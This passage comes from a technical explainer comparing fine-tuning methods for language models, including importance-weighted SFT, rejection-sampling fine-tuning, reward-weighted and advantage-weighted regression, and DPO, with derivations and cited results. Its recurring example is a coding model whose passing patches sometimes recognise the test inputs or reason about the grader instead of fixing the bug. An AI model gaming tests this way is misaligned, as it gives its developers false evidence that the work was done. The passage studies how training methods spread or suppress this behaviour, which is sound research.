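which is SFT with a weight of q/π_ref on each accepted sample. This bound is tight when π = q, so Qin and Springenberg let q be a lagging copy of the model as it trains. They call the method importance-weighted SFT. In the lever example, suppose the program fits the model fully, sets q to the result, and repeats. The odds of pulling right go from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1, 8:1 and onward, so the policy ends up always pulling right without collecting any new data. The weights make this possible because they contain how often the reference policy tried each lever, and the left lever's share of the successes is smaller than its share of the tries.

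Training can be unstable because the weights, like the whole-rollout ratios that PPO avoids, can become enormous for long outputs, so Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth them. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 curated reasoning traces. It scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for a model trained with plain SFT on traces from the same project. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, so the difference is three problems. The traces came from a Gemini model whose probabilities they couldn't obtain, so they used the starting Qwen model as a stand-in for π_ref, which weakens the link between the experiment and the theory.

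*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports a less encouraging result for importance-weighted SFT, which scored 5.1% on a mathematics benchmark with a small Llama model, against 8.7% for plain SFT. The rival method weights each example by the model's current probability of producing it. For a whole text y*, this turns the SFT gradient ∇log π(y*) into π(y*) ∇log π(y*) = ∇π(y*), which is the expected-reward gradient for a grader that accepts only y*.

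Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that this method also has a drawback. Examples to which the model already assigns high probability get more weight, which raises their probability further, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. After training on 10,000 medical questions with this method, a Llama model averaged 29.2%, compared with 33.4% after plain SFT and 31.4% before fine-tuning. Adding a KL penalty for diverging from the original model raised the score to 42.0%. With 100,000 questions, the method beat plain SFT even without the penalty.

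### Conditioning on success

Suppose there are plenty of accepted samples from one policy, the model is flexible enough to fit them perfectly, and SFT runs until it converges. The result is the distribution of the policy's outputs given that they are correct:

π(y | correct) = π(y)/p for correct outputs, and 0 for the rest.

This is the reweighted target from Ghosh and colleagues' scheme, specialised to rewards of 0 and 1. *RL's Razor* (2025) includes a short proof that it is also the nearest always-correct distribution to the original policy. For any distribution q that produces only correct outputs,

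KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖π(· | correct)) − log p.

The first term is zero only when q is the conditional distribution, so the smallest possible divergence is −log p. This is 0.69 for a prompt the model solves half the time and 4.6 for one it solves 1% of the time.

Russo proves that exact conditioning on success can never lower the success rate. When it fails, the policy hardly changes. In Russo's example, one lever succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the policy starts by pulling each equally often. One round of conditioning raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain. Each round multiplies the odds of pulling the better lever by 0.505/0.495, so it would take about 230 rounds to reach 99:1.

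Further rounds help there because the same action sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If the grader always gives the same output the same verdict, one exact round is enough. For the earlier bug, with 30% real repairs, 10% test recognition and 60% failures, one exact round removes the failures and reaches the 75:25 target, keeping the three-to-one ratio of real repairs to test recognition. Every rollout then passes, so the filter removes nothing and further rounds don't change the policy.

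### Repeated gradient steps

Gradient ascent on expected reward gives a different result for the same bug. Suppose each of the three kinds of attempt has its own logit, and training takes very small steps along the exact gradient, recomputing it from the updated policy each time. When the success rate reaches 90%, the odds of a real repair against test recognition have grown from 3:1 to about 8:1. At 99% they are about 24:1, and they keep growing.

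On a single prompt, the gradients of p and log p point in the same direction, so the choice between them makes no difference here. SFT on a fixed set of accepted samples also starts in that direction and at first widens the odds, but the odds return to 3:1 as it converges. The two methods differ because gradient ascent gets a new target after every step, while SFT's target stays fixed.

The odds grow because each update raises a correct answer's logit in proportion to how often the model already gives that answer. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves this for GRPO in a model with a separate logit for each answer. If one correct answer is more likely than another, the expected update increases the ratio between them. The paper also shows that every policy that gives only correct answers has the maximum expected reward and a gradient of zero, so the final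 mix of correct answers depends on the course of training. In the paper's simulations, GRPO settled on one correct answer even when all of them started out equally likely, because whichever answer happened to come up more often in the early samples became more likely. An answer with a probability much lower than 1/N rarely appears in a group of N rollouts, so it has little chance of recovering.

Chance also affects RFT. Fitting eight accepted samples exactly would eliminate the test-recognising answer 10% of the time (0.75 to the eighth power), and later rounds couldn't bring it back. But sampling noise alone doesn't favour the more common answer on average, whereas the gradient does. Online RFT of the kind Kim and colleagues use takes some gradient steps on each batch and then resamples, so it falls between exact conditioning and gradient ascent.

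Large models do lose variety under RL, though shared weights make the cause harder to isolate than in a simulation. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs for the proof checker Lean. The GRPO-trained model did much better than the original model with a single attempt, but worse with 16. On one problem they examined closely, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times. They attribute the narrowing to the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. RFT reduces KL(target‖π), which is large if the model drops any correct answer, while RL with a KL penalty reduces KL(π‖target), which can stay small even if the model drops some.

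For the bug with five passing attempts out of eight (three real repairs, one that recognised the test inputs and one that reasoned about the grader), exact conditioning on passing would give 60%, 20% and 20%. Reasoning about the grader would rise from one attempt in eight to one in five because the failures were removed, but there would still be one such attempt for every three real repairs. Repeated gradient steps on separate logits would shift the mix towards the most common way to pass, which is real repair for this bug but could be reasoning about the grader for another.

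## Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression

A filter either keeps or discards each sample, but many graders, such as reward models and checklists, can give scores in between. For example, a web page might meet 20 of the 26 items on a checklist. *Reward-weighted regression* (RWR) keeps every sample and multiplies its SFT loss by a non-negative function of its reward. If the rewards are 0 and 1 and are used directly as the weights, RWR is the same as rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

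### Expectation maximization

Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learning rule from 1989 that does not follow the gradient of expected reward. They found conditions that guarantee the rule raises the average reward, even when it changes the parameters a lot. Their proof relates the rule to *expectation maximization* (EM), a statistical method that alternates between two steps, each of which raises the same lower bound.

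Suppose all rewards are positive, and let q be any distribution over outputs. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

log J = log Σ q(y) [π(y) r(y)/q(y)] ≥ Σ q(y) log [π(y) r(y)/q(y)].

The E-step holds the policy fixed and maximizes the right-hand side over q. The maximum is at q(y) = π(y) r(y)/J, which makes every bracket equal to J, so the two sides are equal. The M-step then holds q fixed and changes the policy. Only Σ q(y) log π(y) depends on the policy, so this step is SFT on samples from q, or equivalently SFT on the policy's own samples weighted by reward. Since the bound equaled log J before the M-step, any change that raises the bound also raises J. The two steps are the reweighting and projection of Ghosh and colleagues, derived differently.

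The word "regression" comes from robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) trained controllers for simulated robot arms. Their policy outputs a motor command plus Gaussian noise, so the M-step becomes a weighted least-squares fit. An arm with three degrees of freedom learned to trace a figure of eight after about two hours of real-time training, with motor commands almost identical to the analytical optimum. An arm with seven degrees of freedom took about six hours and traced the figure almost as well, but its commands were further from optimal.

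### Many rounds

If the model fits q exactly in every round, each round multiplies an output's probability by its reward and rescales. After k rounds,

π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) r(y)^k,

where ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose a model gives an excellent answer with probability 0.01 and a mediocre one with probability 0.99, and the grader gives them rewards of 1 and 0.5. The odds of the excellent answer start at 1 to 99 and double every round. After six rounds they are 64 to 99, and after seven they are 128 to 99, so the excellent answer has overtaken the mediocre one with a probability of 0.56. After fourteen rounds its probability is above 0.99.

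*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves that repeated reward-weighted regression converges to an optimal policy, even in tasks with many steps, if rewards are positive and the starting policy gives every action some probability. The proof assumes a policy that can fit any target exactly. Štrupl and colleagues expect a neural network to converge to a local optimum at best.

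Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average policy gradient, but it does change RWR. If the two answers earned 2 and 1.5, the odds of the better answer would grow by a third each round, and it would take sixteen rounds to overtake the other. Štrupl and colleagues note, as Dayan and Hinton did earlier, that such shifts can slow convergence. A trainer whose rewards can be negative must shift or transform them before using RWR, and the choice of shift or transformation affects the result.

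### The best policy under a KL penalty

Exponential weights avoid the problem with shifts, and they follow from the common recipe that subtracts a KL penalty from the expected reward. Write π_ref for the reference model and β for the size of the penalty. The objective is

J(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log (π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Now define a target distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

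where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

J(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on simulating RL for black-box agents, gives a similar proof.

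In the earlier example, three answers have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the second earns a reward. The second answer has weight exp(1/β) and the others have weight 1. At β = 0.5 its weight is about 7.4, so its probability becomes 0.2 × 7.4 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 7.4), or about 0.65.

| β | First (wrong) | Second (right) | Third (wrong) | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
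| 1 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 1.27 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |

The probability ratio between the two wrong answers stays at seven to one for every positive β, because outputs with equal reward have equal weight. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies every weight and Z by the same factor, so the factor cancels.

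Small penalties barely restrain the optimum. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.04, as in the DeepSeekMath run, a right answer's weight would be exp(25), or about 72 billion. If such a run stays close to its starting point, it does so mostly because training stops early.

### Fitting the target

The formula for π* gives its probabilities only up to the unknown Z, and a training program can't sample from it directly. It can sample from the reference model and correct with weights. Maximum likelihood on samples from π* would maximise

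Σ π*(y) log π(y) = (1/Z) E_ref[exp(r(y)/β) log π(y)],

which is SFT on the reference model's outputs with weight exp(r/β).

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, turned this into a practical method (AWR) for simulated robots and game characters. In each round, AWR collects new samples and stores them with recent ones. It then fits a value function, which predicts the reward expected from a given situation. Finally, it trains the policy on the stored samples with weights exp(A/β), where A is the reward obtained minus the prediction. AWR caps the weights because a few can become very large.

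For a single prompt, subtracting a baseline inside the exponential multiplies every weight by the same number and leaves the target unchanged. But the baseline does change how much each prompt counts relative to the others, because the practical method leaves out Z, which differs from prompt to prompt. For example, if β = 0.25 and rewards are 0 or 1, every answer to a prompt that the model always gets right has a weight of about 55 without a baseline, even though these answers contain no information about what to change. Subtracting the baseline reduces that weight to 1.

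In Peng and colleagues' experiments, AWR averaged 5,813 points on a simulated two-legged walker, compared with 2,617 for PPO and 406 for RWR with exponential weights but no baseline. On a simulated humanoid, AWR scored 4,996, while soft actor-critic, a method that learns the value of individual actions, scored 8,048. Removing parts of AWR one at a time showed that the baseline and the reuse of old samples mattered most.

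The reference in AWR is whatever policy produced the samples, so it moves as training goes on. If one exact round multiplies probabilities by exp(r/β), then k rounds multiply them by exp(kr/β), the same as one round with a penalty of β/k. Two rounds at β = 0.5 give the table's row for β = 0.25. AWR therefore limits the change per round and puts no limit on the total distance from the original model. (Keeping more old samples slows it down, because the reference is then a mixture of more past policies.)

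Two related methods reweight actions using a learned estimate of their value. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018), or MPO, uses these estimates in its E-step and ordinary supervised learning in its M-step. Eysenbach and colleagues describe MPO as sampling actions from the policy, giving more weight to those with high expected reward, and training the policy to imitate the reweighted actions. *AWAC* (2020), short for advantage weighted actor critic, combines learned values with maximum-likelihood policy updates so that a robot can start from recorded demonstrations and keep improving through its own experience.

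Five of the coding model's eight attempts at the bug passed, so the advantages are 0.375 for a pass and −0.625 for a failure. At β = 0.25, the AWR weights are 4.5 and 0.08 respectively. A failed attempt still has a positive weight, and its probability falls only because the passing attempts have larger weights. An exact fit would raise the share of passing attempts from 63% to 99%, while the ratio of real repairs to test recognition to reasoning about the grader among them would stay at 3:1:1.

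### The first AWR step

If the samples come from the current policy, the exponential weights can be expanded as a series:

E[exp(A/β) ∇log π] = E[∇log π] + (1/β) E[A ∇log π] + (1/2β²) E[A² ∇log π] + …

The first term is zero for the same reason that a baseline has no effect on average. The second is the policy gradient divided by β. When β is large compared with the advantages, the remaining terms are small, and the first AWR step is close to a policy-gradient step scaled by 1/β.

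With rewards of 0 and 1 and a single prompt, the higher-order terms can't change the direction. The sum is exactly [exp((1 − p)/β) − exp(−p/β)] ∇p, where p is the success rate. For p = 0.2 and β = 10, the factor multiplying ∇p is 0.103, close to 1/β = 0.1. For p = 0.2 and β = 0.25, it is 24, six times 1/β. With several prompts, a small β gives more weight to the hard ones. At β = 0.25, the factor is 51 for a prompt the model solves 1% of the time, 7 for one it solves half the time and 1.2 for one it solves 95% of the time.

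With graded rewards, the first AWR step can also differ in direction from the policy gradient. In the earlier example, three answers had probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0.9 and 0, and a policy-gradient step made the best answer less likely. That step raises the second-best answer's logit 4.4 times as much as the best answer's, whereas the first AWR step at β = 0.1 raises the best answer's logit almost nine times as much as the second-best's. As with RFT, the match with the policy gradient gets worse after the first step.

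### Two directions of KL

AWR and KL-penalised RL can have the same target policy π* but minimise different divergences from it. AWR's weighted SFT, like RFT, minimises KL(π*‖π), which is large if the model gives very low probability to outputs that are common under π*. Maximising the KL-penalised objective minimises KL(π‖π*), which is large if the model often produces outputs that are rare under π*.

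If the model can represent π*, both divergences reach their minimum of zero at π*, so both methods produce the same policy if they run to convergence. If it can't, they may produce very different policies. Suppose a patch must rename a function in two files. Either of two new names will do, but the tests pass only if the names match. A toy model picks the name in each file independently, so it can't represent "either name, as long as they match". (A real language model would condition its second choice on its first.) The toy model starts by using each name half the time, so half its patches pass. At β = 0.25, the target gives 49% probability to each matching pair and about 1% to each mismatched pair.

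In the target, each name still appears half the time in each file. The best fit by weighted SFT is therefore the policy the toy model started with, and half its patches still fail. The policy that minimises the opposite divergence uses one of the two names about 98% of the time in both files, and 96% of its patches pass. The two names are equally good, and chance determines which one the policy favours.

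Kruszewski and colleagues trained their Lean provers with a family of divergences that ranges from KL(target‖π) to KL(π‖target). Provers trained near the KL(target‖π) end solved the most theorems when given 256 attempts, while those trained near the other end did best with one attempt.

Steep weights can also hurt a model that can't represent every policy. Ghosh and colleagues trained a policy to cross a small grid of four rooms, with all positions sharing the same parameters, and replaced the expected return with its second, third or fourth power. The policy improved faster at first but could settle at a worse one. Training reached the optimum again when they gradually returned to the first power or changed the divergence to suit the power. In general, if a model already has the best policy it can represent, training with plain reward weights leaves it there, but steeper weights may move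 it away.

### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with a prior multiplied by a likelihood and then rescaled. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) takes the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1, π* is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. On this view, KL-penalised RL is *variational inference*, which approximates a Bayesian posterior with the closest distribution that a model can represent.

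If rewards are 0 or 1, subtracting 1 from each reward turns the weights into probabilities. At β = 0.25, a right answer has weight 1 and a wrong one has weight 0.018. The target is then the original model's distribution over answers, conditioned on a report that the answer is right. Every right answer gets such a report, and so do 1.8% of wrong ones. A smaller β makes the report more reliable.

Korbak and colleagues argue that RL isn't a good formal framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward alone, they say, would collapse a model onto its highest-scoring outputs even if the reward were perfect, so they think the usual recipe works because it matches a target distribution. They also cite a method that minimises the opposite divergence and gives comparable results, though it is not equivalent to RL. One practical benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates the choice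 of target from the method of reaching it. A program could approach the same target without any training, for example by discarding unacceptable outputs and sampling again.

This reading describes where training would end, and it applies only when β is above zero. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that with rewards of 0 and 1, the target approaches the original model's distribution conditioned on success as β shrinks towards zero. But at exactly zero the objective is expected reward alone, which does not preserve the original proportions among correct answers. For the bug with three real repairs to every test-recognising patch, the optimum keeps the three-to-one ratio for every positive β, whereas gradient ascent without a penalty kept widening it.

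With a small positive β, the optimum has those proportions, but the pull towards them is weak, so a run may stop long before it restores them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian equivalence holds as training converges. A model partway through training need not look like a posterior for any β. The paper also notes that in practice an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at the same KL distance. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't yet explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training.

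### When luck earns the reward

So far, each output has had a fixed reward. In many environments the same action can turn out well or badly by chance, so selecting on outcomes gives credit to lucky choices. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies this problem in the policies mentioned earlier that take a desired reward as input. Its simplest test is a game with three actions, each equally common in the training data. One is safe and always gives a reward of 1. Another is a gamble that sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. Among the recorded games with a reward of 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used this gamble. A model that imitates those games will gamble a third of the time, however much data it has, and its average reward will be −0.17, compared with 1 for always choosing the safe action.

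To remedy this, Paster and colleagues group episodes so that the groups carry no information about luck, label each episode with its group's average reward, and train on those labels. The maximum score is 1.0 in both the gambling game and the puzzle game 2048. Their method scored 1.0 in the gambling game, where ordinary training on outcomes scored −0.02, and 0.81 in 2048, where ordinary training scored 0.57.

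RWR with plain reward weights is less vulnerable, because it also trains on the gamble's poor outcomes, with low weights. Štrupl and colleagues show that with enough samples, each action's probability is multiplied by its expected reward, so the luck averages out. Exponential weights, however, can favour an action with a lower average reward. In Štrupl and colleagues' counterexample, a safe action always earns 1, and a gamble earns 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2/3. With weights of 3^r, the safe action has weight 3, but the gamble has an average weight of (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 9 = 3.67, so repeated training converges to gambling. This refutes Peters and Schaal's belief that any positive, strictly increasing and suitably normalised transformation of the reward would leave the best policy unchanged.

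The same arithmetic applies to AWR if it uses raw outcomes. In this game, the gamble has the higher average weight whenever β is below 1.44. KL-penalised RL avoids this problem because it averages the rewards before exponentiating. If both actions start out equally likely and β = 0.5, the KL-penalised optimum takes the safe action 66% of the time, while an exact AWR fit takes it 28% of the time. When rewards are random, the two methods therefore no longer have the same target. MPO and AWAC also estimate an action's average reward before exponentiating, so they avoid the error to the extent that their learned values are accurate.

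This kind of luck affects a language model's rewards when a judge model scores the same answer inconsistently, or when an agent's success depends on what a simulated user happens to reply. Tests that fail at random are less of a problem. If rewards are 0 or 1 and passes get more weight than failures, an output's average weight rises linearly with its chance of passing, so a more reliable patch still ranks above a less reliable one. But a single round can leave much of the unreliable behavior in place, as it did in Qin and Springenberg's lever example.

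## Direct preference optimization

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one. RLHF trains a reward model on such choices and then runs RL against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the choices. DPO makes the preferred output in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

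### Solving for the reward

The best policy under a KL penalty of size β is π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Rafailov and colleagues get rid of the unknown Z with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard model of choices in which only the difference between two rewards matters:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

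Here σ is the logistic function, not the standard deviation from GRPO. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so their rewards contain the same β log Z term, which cancels in the subtraction.

For the policy in training, write h(y) = β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Rafailov and colleagues call this the *implicit reward*. If the judge preferred y_w and rejected y_l, the DPO loss for the pair is

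−log σ(h(y_w) − h(y_l)).

An ordinary reward model has the same loss, with its own score in place of h.

### What an update does

Differentiating the loss shows that each pair moves the parameters in the direction

β σ(h(y_l) − h(y_w)) [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)].

The bracket is an SFT gradient on the preferred output minus an SFT gradient on the rejected one. The factor σ(h(y_l) − h(y_w)) is a weight between 0 and 1, and it is larger when h ranks the pair wrongly. The weight depends on how much training has changed the log-probabilities of the two outputs. With β = 0.1, it is about 0.05 if training has raised the log-probability of the preferred output by 30 more than that of the rejected one, and about 0.95 if the difference is 30 the other way. Before training, π equals π_ref and h is zero everywhere, so every pair has a weight of 1/2, even if the model is far more likely to write the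 rejected output.

The weight also lets training reach an equilibrium when the judge doesn't always prefer the same output. Suppose the judge prefers A to B in 70% of comparisons. The gradients from the two kinds of comparison cancel when σ(h(A) − h(B)) = 0.7. At that point, training has multiplied the odds of A against B by 5.4 if β = 0.5, and by about 4,800 if β = 0.1. If the judge prefers A every time, the gradients never cancel, and the loss keeps falling as B's probability goes to zero, however large β is. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

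### The first step is a policy gradient

Suppose the program samples y and y′ independently from the current model, which on the first step is also the reference. Write g(y) for ∇log π(y) and p(y, y′) for the probability that the judge prefers y to y′. Every weight is 1/2, so the expected step is

(β/2) E[p(y, y′)(g(y) − g(y′)) + (1 − p(y, y′))(g(y′) − g(y))]
= (β/2) E[(2p(y, y′) − 1)(g(y) − g(y′))].

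Swapping y and y′ flips the sign of both factors, so the g(y) and g(y′) terms contribute equally, and the expression becomes β E[(2p(y, y′) − 1) g(y)]. Averaging p(y, y′) over the opponent y′ gives w(y), the chance that y beats a fresh sample from the model. The −1 drops out because E[g(y)] = 0, which leaves

2β E[w(y) ∇log π(y)].

This is 2β times the REINFORCE step with the win rate against the current model as the reward. The opponent has to stay fixed while we take the gradient, because a model's win rate against itself is always 1/2.

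In the three-answer example, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, suppose the judge always prefers the right answer to a wrong one and flips a coin when both answers are right or both are wrong. The right answer's win rate is 0.9 and each wrong answer's is 0.4. The expected DPO step is then β × (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02), which is β times the REINFORCE step on the original rewards of 0 and 1.

Half of this step comes from the preferred outputs and half from the rejected ones, so SFT on the preferred outputs alone would start in the same direction, but it would end at a different model. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that SFT on preferred samples, if it converges exactly, reaches a win rate over the original model of 0.5 plus twice the variance of w. Ghosh and colleagues' formula for reweighting gives the same number when the average reward is 1/2. In the example,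 this win rate is 0.58, while always giving the right answer would have a win rate of 0.9.

The link to REINFORCE holds only for the first step and only for on-policy pairs. After that step, h is no longer zero, so different pairs have different weights, and the pairs come from an earlier version of the model. Drawing fresh pairs and resetting the reference to the current model before every step could restore the link, but ordinary DPO does neither. Fresh pairs alone aren't enough. Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate, even when the pairs always come from the current model. In the training runs of *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), the loss kept falling, but win rate and the share of pairs ranked correctly moved together only early on.

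DPO has a similar link to GRPO. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) pairs each passing rollout with each failing one and rewrites the unclipped GRPO update for rewards of 0 and 1 as a weighted average of the differences in ∇log π within the pairs. It proves that DPO uses the same differences with different positive weights. In the bug example, five attempts passed and three failed, which gives 15 pairs. The patch that recognises the test inputs is the preferred output in three of them, and so is each real repair. A human judge could compare two passing patches and prefer the real repair, but a test script gives both the same reward.

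### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

DPO and RL against a reward model end at the same policy under these assumptions:

- The judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- Both methods use the same pairs, reference model and β.
- The pairs connect all the outputs that matter, so that the choices determine their relative rewards.
- The policy can represent π*, and the reward model can represent the same reward functions as the policy's log-ratios.
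- Both methods find the exact optimum of their objectives.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that a log-ratio can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, so omitting the reward model loses nothing if the policy is flexible enough. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) extends the equivalence to repeated rounds. With exact optimization and the same data, online DPO, which collects new pairs from the current policy, produces the same sequence of policies as refitting a reward model each round and switching to the best policy under that model.

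*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO's target is not the distribution given in the original DPO paper, although the derivation above leads to that distribution when all the assumptions hold.

Real choices may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the data contain all three comparisons equally often, the fitted rewards are equal. If they contain only A–B and B–C pairs, the fitted rewards imply that A beats C 84% of the time, but the judge prefers C 70% of the time. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) finds that, in the general case, DPO's optimum usually has no closed form and depends on how the trainer samples the pairs.

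### Pairs from elsewhere

Developers often reuse public collections of pairs that other models wrote. The average of ∇log π over those outputs isn't zero, so the derivation of the win-rate gradient fails at its first step. A second problem is that the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so the policy can lower the loss while moving probability to outputs outside the collection, which no judge has seen. Zhang and Ranganath give this as one reason why a lower loss doesn't always bring a higher win rate.

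DPO can even make the preferred output less likely, because outputs share parameters. If every output had its own logit, the update would raise the preferred output's logit and lower the rejected one's, so the preferred output would become more likely. Suppose instead that one parameter controls how many redundant input checks the coding model adds to a patch, and the model writes patches with one check 30% of the time, none 30% of the time and two 40% of the time. The data contain a single pair, in which the judge preferred one check to none. The update raises the parameter, which increases the logit of patches with two checks twice as much as that of patches with one. Raising the parameter by 1 takes the preferred patch from 30% down to 20%, the rejected one from 30% to 7%, and the patch with two checks from 40% to 73%. The loss still falls, because the rejected patch's probability dropped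 by a larger factor than the preferred one's. Pairs sampled from the model would have included patches with two checks, and the judge could have marked them down.

Poor coverage also weakens the KL penalty. RL averages the penalty over the current policy's outputs, whereas offline DPO, which trains on a fixed collection of outputs, controls log-ratios only on those outputs. Keeping the policy close to the reference everywhere requires a collection that covers everything the policy might write.

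### Why RL with a reward model still wins

In Rafailov and colleagues' own tests, DPO did better than RL. With a 6-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. But many later comparisons have favoured online methods. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues ask why, given that the reward model learns only from the same preference pairs as DPO, and sampling from the policy adds no information about the raters' preferences.

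They first prove that, in an idealised case, fitting a reward model and then finding its best policy gives the same set of solutions as DPO. This requires that the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions, that the policy class contains the relevant optima, and that both stages find exact optima. The proof uses the fact that maximum likelihood picks the same solution whether we describe the candidates as rewards or as policies. The result holds for any collection of preference pairs, but with poor coverage there may be many solutions, and the two methods could find different ones.

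*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* then compared the methods on Reddit summaries with Pythia models, using the DPO loss for both so that only the data differed. For the online version, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on the original pairs ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. The policy generated these summaries only once, at the start of the round. The table, from the paper's later version, gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones.

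| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for online DPO's advantage over offline DPO. One was that extra samples make optimization easier. More prompts should then help, but nearly tripling the online training set raised the smaller model only from 56.1% to 56.6%. Another was that reward models gain from more varied data, in which case the advantage should shrink on a narrow dataset. When the dataset contained only pairs written by the SFT model, a round of online DPO still raised the offline model from 56.8% to 65.2%.

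They favour an explanation based on the *generation–verification gap*, which means that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. A reward model only has to score a finished summary. A policy has to choose each word based on all the possible continuations, so it is more complicated to learn from the same pairs. On this account, the first stage finds a simple reward function, and RL then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple reward functions. Offline DPO searches all policies, so it needs more data to find a good one. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

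If the explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when checking an output is as hard as writing one. With two-word summaries, online DPO scored 23.2% and offline DPO scored 21.9%. When the reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO scored 0.354.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that explicit reward models often rank new answers better than implicit ones, but reject the explanation that implicit models do worse because they must also learn to generate answers. An implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model, so a correct answer that rises from one in a trillion to three in a trillion can get a high reward even though the model will almost never write it. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model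 to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, and are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, but generated no correct routes.

Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on the exact words. Raising the reward of one answer may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. In tests on six models, implicit reward models did worse on paraphrased and translated answers but about as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. This could also explain the two cases where Swamy and colleagues saw no online advantage. One used two-word summaries, which leave little room for paraphrase, and the other used a word-overlap reward, which itself depends on the exact words.

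*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found that in creative writing, where no program can check the answer, Qwen3 models could pick stories from their own samples that were better than their average story. The advantage grew with the number of samples and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one. This supports the premise that judging can be easier than writing, but the paper doesn't compare online with offline training, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

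*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to grade its own answers gave no gain over prompting the same model to grade them, whereas a trained 32-billion-parameter grader did help. This suggests that an easy-to-check task isn't enough if the grader is too weak. Swamy and colleagues saw no benefit from larger reward models, but they were working on summaries, which may be easier to judge than mathematics.

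*Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge code and compared offline DPO with GRPO. On a test of picking the best of several programs, GRPO led by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.65 at 14 billion. At 14 billion, DPO matched a version of GRPO that takes several updates per batch of samples, using less than a quarter of the compute. The two methods differ in their loss as well as their data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect Swamy and colleagues proposed, but it suggests that the online advantage depends on scale.

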